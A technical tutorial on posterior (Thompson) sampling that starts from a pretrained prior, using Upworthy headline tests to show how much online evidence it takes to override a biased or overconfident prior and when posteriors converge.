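# Combining a pretrained prior with online evidence by posterior sampling

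## What does it mean to start from a pretrained prior and learn online?

Posterior sampling is a method for making repeated choices under uncertainty. The agent, which may be a person or a program, holds a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. For each choice, it draws one possibility at random from this distribution, acts as though that possibility were true, observes the result and revises the distribution. A statistician can write the starting distribution, called the prior, by hand. A prior that comes from earlier data, for instance through a trained model, is a pretrained prior. Learning online means revising that prior with the results of the agent's own choices as they come in.

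*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with a news site that has just published an article. The site can make a first guess from the headline at how engaging the article will be, and its remaining uncertainty shrinks as readers see the article. Upworthy, a US publisher, tested its headlines on live traffic and left an archive from 2013 to 2015. According to *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024), an average Upworthy test compared 4.64 versions of an article's packaging and showed each version 3,569 times, for about 54 clicks, a click rate of 1.52%. In one test, three headlines for a story about New York's water drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, 19 from 2,639 and 34 from 2,734. The last, which mentioned Yoko Ono, had more than twice the click rate of the first. Each time the site showed a weaker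 headline, it gave up some chance of a click, and news articles typically go stale within a day or two.

### The bandit problem and the agent's beliefs

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each available action is an arm. In every round the agent pulls one arm and receives a random reward, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Arm $j$ has a fixed mean reward $\mu_j$ that the agent does not know. The horizon, $T$, is the number of rounds over which the agent's performance counts. For the news site, the arms are the candidate headlines, a round is one visit, and $T$ is the number of visits before the story goes stale.

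The problem is hard because the agent sees a reward only for the arm it pulled. When a reader sees one headline, we don't learn how they would have responded to another. Showing a headline we are unsure about may reveal that it is better than the current best, but we should expect fewer clicks in the meantime.

Write $Z$ for whatever the agent knows before the first round, such as the text of the headline, and $\eta$ for the unknown quantity, such as the click rate. The prior $p(\eta \mid Z)$ is the belief before any reader has responded. The likelihood $p(Y \mid \eta)$ is the probability of a response $Y$ if the click rate were $\eta$. Bayes' rule multiplies them to give the posterior, the belief after $t$ responses:

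$$p(\eta \mid Z, Y_1,\dots,Y_t)\ \propto\ p(\eta \mid Z)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} p(Y_\tau \mid \eta)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

For yes-or-no rewards the usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$, with mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each click adds one to $\alpha$ and each non-click adds one to $\beta$, so people call the two parameters pseudo-counts. Their sum is the prior's strength, meaning the number of observations it is worth. Strength matters as much as the mean. Ye and colleagues note that a predicted click rate of 1% could stand for 100 impressions with 1 click or for 1,000 impressions with 10. Data from 300 real readers would outweigh the first prior but not the second, and the prediction alone doesn't determine which strength is right.

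An uninformative prior does not avoid the issue either. Zhao (2026) notes in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that platforms often start every new item from the uniform prior Beta(1,1), which has a mean success rate of 50%. For headlines with an average success rate of 1.5%, this is too optimistic by a factor of more than thirty. The prior is worth only two observations, but every new arm still has to collect a run of failures before it stops looking like the best option on the page.

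A pretrained prior can come from earlier tasks of the same kind, the logs of a previous system, a neural network trained on either, or a language model that reads the text. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores a new comment from its wording. The system converts the score into Beta pseudo-counts and updates them every hour with impressions and clicks.

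An example with two arms shows what can go wrong. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.5, which the agent knows. Arm B has a mean reward of 0.6, but the agent's prior for it is Beta(4,16), with mean 0.2 and strength 20. This prior is biased, meaning that it puts most of its probability on wrong values but still puts some near the truth.

### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest mean reward among the $K$ arms and $N_j(T)$ the number of times the agent pulls arm $j$ in $T$ rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define regret as

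$$R_T(\mu)\;=\;T\mu^* - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\mu_j\,\mathbb{E}[N_j(T)]\;=\;\sum_{j=1}^{K}(\mu^*-\mu_j)\,\mathbb{E}[N_j(T)]$$

This is frequentist regret, because it holds the true environment $\mu=(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K)$ fixed. In the two-arm example, each pull of A adds 0.1 to the regret, so an agent that pulls A for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100.

Bayesian regret averages the same quantity over a prior $p$ on environments:

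$$BR_T\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p}\big[R_T(\mu)\big]$$

It matters a great deal which prior does the averaging. Take the agent that pulls A for 1,000 rounds and average its regret over its own prior for B. The answer is about 0.08, against a true loss of 100, because Beta(4,16) gives B only a 0.2% chance of beating A, and then usually by a little. A wrong prior can make a bad policy look nearly perfect. Cai and colleagues average instead over the distribution that the tasks actually come from, which gives the typical loss over a long run of different articles. (They also divide by $T$, to get a loss per round.)

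### Thompson sampling

A greedy policy, which always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean, can get stuck on a bad arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a uniform prior on each. If the greedy policy starts with the worst arm and succeeds twice, it will probably stay there, because its estimate for that arm drifts towards 0.7 while its estimates for the untried arms remain at 0.5.

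Thompson sampling, the standard form of posterior sampling, replaces the mean with a random draw:

1. Sample a hypothesis from the current posterior, that is, one plausible mean reward for every arm.
2. Pull the arm that is best under that hypothesis.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule, and return to step 1.

The draw in step 1 is a plausible click rate, not a simulated click, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. An arm with a wide posterior sometimes produces a high draw and gets tried, while an arm that the data have shown to be poor almost never does.

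In an example from Russo and colleagues, arm 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 pulls, arm 2 in 400 of 1,000, and arm 3 in two of five. Starting from uniform priors, Thompson sampling now picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one, which is why the method is also called probability matching. The probabilities match because, given the data so far, the sampled hypothesis has the same distribution as the truth, so the arm that is best under the sample has the same distribution as the arm that is truly best.

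William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, proposed the idea in 1933, before the word "bandit" was used for such problems. He had clinical trials in mind, where a conventional experiment keeps giving half the patients the worse treatment until the analysis is done. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes his argument that even "meagre" data may properly guide a choice that cannot wait for more. Thompson made each treatment's share of patients exactly equal to the probability that it is better, and his reason was a kind of fairness. If treatment 1 is better with probability $P$ and goes to a share $f$ of patients, the risk of wrongly giving treatment 1 is $(1-P)f$ and the risk of wrongly giving treatment 2 is $P(1-f)$. The two risks are equal when $f=P$.

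In the follow-up paper *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) tested the rule on a machine he had made from a cardboard box lid and ball bearings, which he shuffled to produce random draws. He compared a treatment that always failed with one that failed half the time. In four runs of 40 trials each, the treatment that always failed was chosen 5, 9, 7 and 5 times. He also gave the machine an "unfavorable start" and was pleased at how quickly the results reversed it. This was an early test of a biased prior, though he published no figures for those runs. Academic researchers then largely ignored the method for decades, until two articles on its practical performance revived interest and companies such as Microsoft and Google adopted it.

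### The upper-confidence rule

A rival family of methods needs no random draw. An upper-confidence method gives each arm the highest value that the data still allow and pulls the arm for which this value is highest. The basic version is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced in 2002. It starts with one pull of every arm. After that, with $t$ rounds played, it pulls the arm with the largest value of

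$$\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward from arm $j$ so far and $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. The square root is a safety margin. For any given number of pulls, the probability that the arm's true mean lies above the whole expression is at most $t^{-4}$. The margin shrinks as an arm gets more pulls and grows slowly while the agent neglects it.

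On the three arms above, with 2,005 rounds played, the formula gives 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14. UCB1 therefore pulls arm 3 with certainty, whereas Thompson sampling would pull it 18% of the time. If the arm's average stayed at 0.4, UCB1 would keep pulling it until it had roughly 145 pulls. The margin is so cautious that arm 3's value is more than twice the maximum possible reward of 1.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's frequentist regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that this rate is the best possible up to a constant factor. The guarantee holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, and UCB1 uses no prior that could mislead it. But UCB1 learns slowly: at the end of an average Upworthy test, after about 16,500 total showings, the margin for each version would still be 7.4 percentage points, nearly five times the average click rate, and UCB1 would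 still be spreading visits fairly evenly over the versions. Auer and colleagues also tried a variant that adjusts the margin to the variance of the observed rewards. It did substantially better in their experiments, but they could not prove a bound for it.

### The Bayes-optimal policy

Neither Thompson sampling nor UCB1 plans ahead. A policy that did so would weigh each pull by its immediate reward and also by what the result would be worth in later rounds. The Bayes-optimal policy does this exactly. It is the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected total reward under the agent's own prior $p$:

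$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,\Big|\,\mu\right]\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. The same policy minimises Bayesian regret under that prior.

To find it, one treats the posterior as the state of the problem and works backwards from the last round, where the best action is the arm with the highest posterior mean. In each earlier round, one adds the expected value of the next state to each arm's posterior mean and picks the arm with the largest total. This is hard because there are so many states. With two arms and clicks as rewards, a state is four counts, the successes and failures on each arm, and there are about 42 billion states over 1,000 rounds. With ten arms there are more than $10^{41}$.

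Peter Whittle, a mathematician, recalled that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Some cases can now be solved exactly. Jacko computed the exact policy for two arms on an ordinary computer in a few minutes for about 1,000 rounds and in a few days for about 4,000. A simpler method works when the problem is endless, the arms are independent, and later rewards count for steadily less. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) recounts that researchers had long thought this case intractable when Gittins and Jones found that the optimal policy is to compute one number for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest. With a finite horizon, this method is only approximate. For many arms, or for beliefs that are represented by a neural network and do not reduce to a few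 counts, the exact policy is still infeasible to compute, and Thompson sampling is a common substitute.

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward under its prior, so it can do poorly in the actual environment if the prior is wrong. In the two-arm example, the agent expects to lose 0.3 on its first pull of B, since it expects 0.2 from B and has a sure 0.5 from A. Under its prior, even perfect knowledge of B would gain it only about 0.08 over 1,000 rounds. It therefore never tries B and loses the full 100. Thompson sampling with the same prior tries B about once in 450 rounds at first, so it has a chance of discovering that B is better.

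A prior is most valuable when there is too little time to experiment. Ye and colleagues ran simulations on the Upworthy archive and compared pure experimentation, a fixed choice based on a language model's prediction, and a combination of the two. Over short horizons, the prediction alone earned 6–7% more clicks than an upper-confidence rule that started without a prior. Over longer horizons it fell behind because it never learned, while the combination stayed ahead of both. An agent therefore has to decide when to stop relying on its prior, since discarding it too early means relearning what it already knew, and an agent that keeps it too long may never see the evidence against it.

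## How much evidence does it take to override a prior?

In the two-arm example, an agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy never pulls arm B, so it never sees a result that could change its estimate of B's reward. If the agent instead saw one result for B every round, whatever it did, its estimate would pass A's reward of 0.5 after about 60 observations.

### Counting successes and failures

Write $\theta$ for a candidate value of B's mean reward. A Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ prior gives $\theta$ a density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. If the mean really were $\theta$, a particular run of $n$ results with $k$ successes would have probability $\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

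$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\times\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}=\theta^{\alpha+k-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+n-k-1}$$

The product has the shape of another Beta density, Beta$(\alpha+k,\ \beta+n-k)$, which is why updating comes down to adding counts. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family like this. Let $s=\alpha+\beta$ be the prior's strength and $m=\alpha/s$ its mean. The posterior mean is then

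$$\frac{\alpha+k}{s+n}=\frac{s}{s+n}\,m+\frac{n}{s+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed success rate. The prior counts as $s$ observations, so after $n$ real ones its weight is $s/(s+n)$. This weight falls to a half when $n = s$ and to a tenth when $n = 9s$.

For arm B, with its Beta(4,16) prior and true mean of 0.6, the expected posterior mean after $n$ observations is $(4+0.6n)/(20+n)$. The last column below gives the agent's probability that B is better than A if exactly 60% of the observations are successes.

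| Observations of B | Prior's share | Expected estimate for B | Probability that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.40 | 10% |
| 60 | 25% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 180 | 10% | 0.56 | 96% |
| 980 | 2% | 0.592 | over 99.99% |

More generally, suppose the estimate has to pass some value $c$ before the agent changes its choice, and the truth $\mu$ lies above $c$. Setting the expected posterior mean equal to $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

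$$n=s\,\frac{c-m}{\mu-c}$$

For B this is $20\times0.3/0.1=60$ observations. The number is proportional to the prior's strength, so a Beta(40,160) prior, with the same mean and ten times the strength, takes 600 observations to override. It also rises steeply as the real advantage shrinks. If B's mean reward were 0.51, the original prior would take 600 observations to override.

These figures are for an average run, and the crossing point varies considerably by chance. After 60 observations, the estimate has reached 0.5 in only about half of runs. Reaching 0.5 in nine runs out of ten takes roughly 130 observations.

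### Gaussian rewards and precision

Many rewards are not yes-or-no, such as the minutes a reader spends on an article. Suppose each observation $x_i$ equals the unknown mean $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. Multiplying the densities adds their exponents:

$$-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(x_i-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

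This is a quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is normal too. Completing the square gives its precision, which is one over the variance, and its mean:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{n}{\sigma^2},\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{m/\tau^2+n\bar{x}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

The posterior precision is the sum of the prior and data precisions, and the posterior mean weights each source in proportion to its precision. With $s=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the prior's weight after $n$ observations is again $s/(s+n)$, so the prior is worth $s$ observations. A prior with twice the standard deviation is therefore worth a quarter as many observations.

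Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out that the posterior mean depends on the observed values but the posterior variance does not. Suppose a biased normal prior has strength 20, and the first 20 observations average ten noise standard deviations away from its mean. The posterior mean is then halfway between the two, at a value that neither the prior nor the data support, and the posterior is exactly as narrow as if they had agreed. Priors with heavier tails than the normal lose influence when the conflict is large.

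### What a prior is worth

We can read the strength of a Beta prior off its parameters. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) lists similar rules for other standard families, but shows that published methods can disagree outside them. For normal data with variance 100 and a heavy-tailed prior (a Student-t with three degrees of freedom), two methods give a prior strength of 33 observations and a third gives 133. The paper proposes that, for a sample of size $N$, the expected strength of the posterior should equal the prior's strength plus $N$. Its own measure meets this requirement and gives 67 observations.

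They also work out a prior that is an even mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2. Alone, each half is worth 25 observations, but the mixture is worth only 13.7 because the agent doesn't know which half applies.

A pretrained prior is rarely worth exactly as many observations as its dataset contains. Neuenschwander and colleagues discuss a trial of the drug secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. The investigators could give the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only six because eight earlier trials supplied a prior for the placebo response. Patients in those trials differed from the new ones in unknown ways, so each old patient had to count for less than one new patient. A click-rate prior from last year's articles should be discounted for the same reason. Even when a prior has a nominal number of observations, that number can be misleading. *What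 is your Prior Worth?* (2026) covers models that estimate many related quantities at once. In these models, the information about each quantity also depends on how it relates to the others, so a prior elicited from a study of a given size may be worth a different number of observations.

A strong prior with the wrong mean can be worse than none. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) takes a true success rate of 0.7 and Beta priors with mean 0.5, and finds that the damage grows with the prior's strength. A short calculation shows where harm begins. Let $d=m-\mu$ be the error in the prior mean and $v$ the variance of one observation. The posterior mean has a smaller expected squared error than the plain average of the data exactly when

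$$d^2<\frac{v}{n}+\frac{2v}{s}$$

When the true value is 0.7 and the prior mean is 0.5, the prior improves the estimate at every sample size as long as its strength is below about 10. A prior this weak reduces the estimate's variance by more than it adds in squared bias. At strength 100, the same prior mean makes the estimate worse from the sixth observation on. The prior for B, which is off by 0.4 with strength 20, makes the estimate worse from the second.

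A prior's effect also varies between datasets. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, distinguish how much information a prior contains from how much it changes the estimate for a given dataset. A strong prior that matches the data changes the estimate very little, so a weaker prior that conflicts with the data can change it more.

### Weighing one hypothesis against another

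A prior is sometimes better described by the probability it gives to particular hypotheses. Dividing Bayes' rule for hypothesis $H_1$ by Bayes' rule for $H_2$ cancels the scaling factor, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\log\frac{P(H_1\mid Y_{1:n})}{P(H_2\mid Y_{1:n})}=\log\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(Y_i\mid H_1)}{p(Y_i\mid H_2)}$$

The posterior log odds equal the prior log odds plus the log likelihood ratio of each observation. Liang illustrates the odds form of Bayes' rule with a medical condition that 1% of people have and a test that is positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99, so the patient has only a 16% chance of having the condition. A second, independent positive result would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the chance to 78%.

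For arm B, compare the true value 0.6 with the rival value 0.5, and give the truth a prior probability of just 0.01. Each success adds $\ln(0.6/0.5)=0.182$ to the log odds in favour of the truth, and each failure subtracts $\ln(0.5/0.4)=0.223$. Since 60% of results are successes, the average gain per observation is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx0.0201$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the rival hypothesis from the truth, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. The prior log odds are $\ln(0.01/0.99)=-4.6$, so reaching even odds takes $4.6/0.0201\approx228$ observations on average.

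The number of observations needed to override a prior grows only logarithmically as the prior probability of the truth shrinks. If that probability is one in ten thousand, reaching even odds takes about 457 observations, and if it is one in a million, about 686. Each further hundredfold reduction adds about 229 observations.

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. After 228 observations the log odds have a standard deviation of about 3, so agents one standard deviation below and above the average give the truth probabilities of 5% and 95%. It takes about 640 observations for 19 runs in 20 to reach even odds.

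The KL divergence between the true value and its rival affects how much evidence is needed far more than the prior does. If the true value is 0.6 and the rival is 0.2, each observation contributes 0.38 nats on average, and about 12 observations make up for a prior of 0.01 on the true value. If the rival is 0.59, it takes about 22,000. In Upworthy's test of headlines for a story about New York's water, the best headline had a click rate of about 1.24% and the worst about 0.56%. An editor who was 99% sure that the best headline would get 0.56%, and gave the other 1% to 1.24%, would need about 1,500 showings to reach even odds, and the site showed that headline 2,734 times.

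The evidence needed to override a Beta prior is proportional to the prior's strength, which is consistent with the logarithmic growth described here. As a Beta prior gets stronger, its density at values far from the peak shrinks exponentially relative to the peak. At 0.6, the density of Beta(4,16) is about 1/1,300 of its peak, and the density of Beta(8,32), which is twice as strong, is about a millionth of its peak. Doubling the strength roughly squares the improbability of the truth, which doubles its logarithm.

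### When beliefs wash out

In this section, "washing out" refers to beliefs, and means that the posterior ends up in the same place whatever the prior was. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this under different conditions.

Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem on when a posterior converges to the truth in 1949. Suppose that the truth is a random draw from the agent's prior, that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two hypotheses imply the same distribution of data. Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the truth. The agent cannot expect to change its mind in any particular direction, because if it did, it should have changed it already. A sequence of probabilities with this property has to converge. Its limit is the belief that an endless record of data would justify, and an endless record identifies the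 truth.

The theorem's guarantee covers every true value of $\theta$ except those in a set to which the agent's prior gives probability zero. In Liang's example, the agent is certain that $\theta=0$, so every other value is in the exceptional set, and the theorem holds even though the agent learns nothing. According to *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018), the objection that the theorem is of little use for a poorly chosen prior misses the point, since a well-chosen prior makes the guaranteed set very large. That is fair for the Beta prior, whose update formula shows that the posterior converges to any true success rate from 0 to 1. It is less reassuring for a pretrained prior whose quality is in doubt.

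Schwartz's 1965 theorem gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates around a fixed truth, without assuming that the truth was drawn from the prior. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states two conditions. There must be statistical tests that separate the truth from everything outside a given neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero as data accumulate. The prior must also put positive probability on hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence. Closeness in KL matters because a hypothesis within $\delta$ nats of the truth loses at most $\delta$ in log-odds against it per observation on average, while a distant one loses more, so any positive prior mass near the truth eventually outweighs the rest.

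Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, proves that for large $n$, a set of hypotheses still has almost no posterior probability after $n$ observations if its prior mass is much smaller than $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ times the prior mass within about $\varepsilon^2$ nats per observation of the truth. The prior disadvantage that data can overcome therefore grows exponentially with the number of observations, as in the two-hypothesis example.

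Schwartz's KL condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives the example of a distribution on an interval of known width and unknown position. The KL divergence between the right position and any wrong one is infinite, because some observations that occur under one are impossible under the other. No prior satisfies the condition, yet the posterior still converges to the true position.

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if two agents start with different priors but agree on which events have probability zero, their forecasts merge as they see the same data. The total variation distance between their forecasts, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, shrinks to zero. This covers forecasts of everything still to come, including the long-run frequency of successes. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) contains a converse, that agreeing on which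 events have probability zero is essentially necessary for merging.

Agents who see the same data can still disagree forever about some events. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, and another starts from a uniform prior over its bias. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next toss converge. But the first agent always gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly one half, while the second always gives it probability 0, because a uniform prior puts no mass on any single point. Merging also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two agents whose priors both exclude the truth can come to share the same wrong forecast.

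By the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that does not depend on the prior as the sample size $n$ grows. This distribution is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ (for a success rate $\mu$, it is $\mu(1-\mu)/n$). The convergence is in total variation distance. As *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) sets it out, the theorem requires a correct and smooth model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, independent observations, and a continuous prior with positive mass around the true parameter values.

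How soon this happens depends on the prior. A simulation in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests that the approximation becomes good at several hundred to several thousand observations. Arm B takes longer. After 1,000 observations, the prior still pulls the estimate down by 0.008, about half a posterior standard deviation, and the posterior's distance from the limiting normal distribution is about 0.2. The pull falls to a tenth of a standard deviation after about 27,000 observations. The agent had enough evidence to prefer B long before that. Evidence that is enough to change a decision can still leave the stated uncertainty quite wrong, and an agent that samples from its posterior uses that uncertainty, as well as the estimate, to choose an arm.

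### Priors that never wash out

A prior over one click rate has one dimension, but a prior over every possible distribution of reading times, or every function from headlines to click rates, has infinitely many. Castillo notes that it typically takes special care to make the prior's influence fade in such models and in high-dimensional ones, where the number of parameters grows with the data.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published the best-known counterexamples in 1986. They showed that the posterior can fail at an ordinary-looking task, finding the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) calls the kind of prior involved "very natural". Freedman had already proved a broader result, that the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior finds the truth form a meagre set, which is negligible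 in the topological sense.

Kleijn says that results like these convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for such problems, and argues that they drew the wrong conclusion. The results show that a condition on the prior is missing. Schwartz had already supplied one, but someone still has to check that a given prior meets it. Doob's theorem doesn't help much here. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) warns that in high dimensions, natural-looking priors can rule out much larger sets than one would expect.

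*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives a case that is easier to follow. An analyst has a guess $H$ at an unknown distribution and uses a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, whose concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets the prior's strength. After $N$ observations, the estimate gives weight $\alpha/(\alpha+N)$ to the guess and the rest to the data. If $\alpha$ is fixed, the weight on the guess shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, as usual. But the analyst doesn't know how far to trust the guess, so he puts a prior on $\alpha$ as well and infers it from the data.

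This goes wrong because a distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so samples from it tend to contain exact repeats, while measurements on a continuous scale contain none. With $\alpha=20$, the chance of 20 draws without a repeat is about one in 1,600, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it more likely. Under Bayes' rule, the absence of repeats is therefore evidence that $\alpha$ is large, which puts a heavy weight on $H$. The estimated strength of the prior then grows with the amount of data.

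The outcome depends on how quickly the prior on $\alpha$ falls off at high values:

- With a half-normal prior, $\alpha$ grows only like the square root of $N$, and the guess washes out.
- With an exponential prior, $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $N$. At a rate of 1, the wrong guess keeps about 32% of the weight for ever.
- With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a very heavy tail, $\alpha$ grows faster than $N$. The posterior converges to $H$, whatever the data look like.

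The prior in this example puts positive probability near every distribution, in the weak sense that its draws can approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely. It fails Schwartz's condition because a continuous truth is infinitely far, in KL divergence, from any distribution on separate points. Linero recommends choosing $\alpha$ by how well the resulting forecasts predict held-out data. Freedman and Diaconis had shown in 1983 that a fixed upper limit on $\alpha$ also restores consistency.

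Similarly, an agent can safely infer the strength of its pretrained prior from online data only if a mismatch between its model and the world cannot be mistaken for evidence that the prior is strong. That strength is usually uncertain, so inferring it from the data looks like the modest choice.

### Zero never recovers

A prior can also fail by giving the truth zero probability. Castillo notes that a set with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability, whatever the data. In the log-odds formula, the prior log odds are then minus infinity, and adding any finite amount of evidence leaves them there.

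The statistician Dennis Lindley named the remedy Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested assigning a probability of one in a million to the moon being made of green cheese, because if you assigned zero, even samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts would not change your mind.

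In practice, a prior probability of one in a million is very different from zero. An agent that compares 0.6 with 0.5, and gives the true value of 0.6 that probability, recovers after about 686 observations. Now suppose its prior for B is instead uniform between 0 and 0.4, perhaps because no arm in the training data had a higher average reward. The posterior concentrates near 0.4, so the agent becomes more and more certain of a wrong value, and it prefers A as firmly after a million observations as after ten.

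### What the data have to be like

Evidence reliably overrides a prior when four conditions hold:

1. **The prior does not exclude the truth.** For a single success rate, any positive density around it is enough. For richer hypotheses, the prior needs mass near the truth in KL divergence.
2. **The likelihood is right.** The theorems above assume that one of the hypotheses describes how the data arise. If none does, the posterior generally settles on the closest one, which may lead to bad choices.
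3. **The data can tell the hypotheses apart.** If a log records only the combined clicks on two headlines that always appear together, no amount of it reveals which headline earns them. Hypotheses that imply the same data keep their prior odds for ever.
4. **Informative data keep coming.** Every count in this section is a count of observations of the uncertain arm. Time spent on other arms adds nothing.

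For an agent that acts, getting enough informative data is the condition that fails most easily. Sixty observations are enough to bring the estimate for B level with A, but each must be a pull of B, and an agent that expects a reward of 0.2 from B has little reason to pull it even once.

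## How is a prior learned from earlier tasks and stored in a neural network?

The prior for arm B, Beta(4,16), could have come from data. An agent that starts from the uniform prior Beta(1,1) and reads a log in which B succeeded 3 times and failed 15 times ends up with exactly this distribution. If B's mean reward was already 0.6 at the time, a log that poor would occur by chance only about once in 4,700 times. The log more likely came from different readers or an older version of the page.

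### Priors from logs and past tasks

The simplest informed prior is the posterior from an earlier dataset. The agent multiplies a flat prior by the likelihood of the offline data and uses the result as its prior when it starts acting.

The posterior does not depend on how the earlier system chose its arms, provided that its choices were based only on results in the log. Each choice then has the same probability under every hypothesis, so that probability cancels in Bayes' rule.

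Some logs contain human preferences but no rewards. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) uses preferences that human raters stated offline to form the prior for posterior sampling. The method models differences in the raters' competence, so a careless rater's preference can change the prior less than a careful rater's. Agnihotri reports that this warm start reduces regret significantly.

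A log is of no direct help with an arm that isn't in it. A newly published article has no clicks, so its prior has to come from other articles. The standard method, empirical Bayes, assumes that the mean reward of every past arm was a draw from one common Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, and picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the past results most probable. For a past arm with $k$ successes in $n$ pulls, the probability of its results, averaged over the Beta distribution, is

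$$\frac{B(\alpha+k,\ \beta+n-k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to one. The fit maximises the product of this quantity over all past arms.

The strength of a prior can be estimated from a collection of past arms, but not from a predicted click rate alone. A Beta distribution with mean $m$ and strength $s$ has variance $m(1-m)/(s+1)$, so the fitted strength depends on how much the past arms differed. If past headlines had true click rates averaging 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the matching prior would have a strength of about 590. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the strength would be about 147.

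### Learning the prior while acting

Empirical Bayes fits a single prior and then treats it as certain, which is risky after only a few past tasks. In *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021) instead use a meta-prior, which is a probability distribution over possible priors. Their agent works through a series of tasks that all share one unknown prior. At the start of each task, it samples a prior from its current distribution and runs ordinary Thompson sampling with that prior until the task ends. It then uses the task's results to update the distribution.

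One of their experiments has two arms and two candidate priors. The first candidate gives arm 1 Beta(6,2) and arm 2 Beta(2,6), and the second has them the other way round. The two start equally likely. A single success on arm 1 makes the first candidate three times as likely as the second, because the two predict success on that arm with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. But even endless pulls on arm 1 provide only limited evidence, because a task is only one draw from the prior, however precisely the agent measures it. If the arm's true mean is 0.75, the ratio from that arm approaches 81 as the number of pulls grows.

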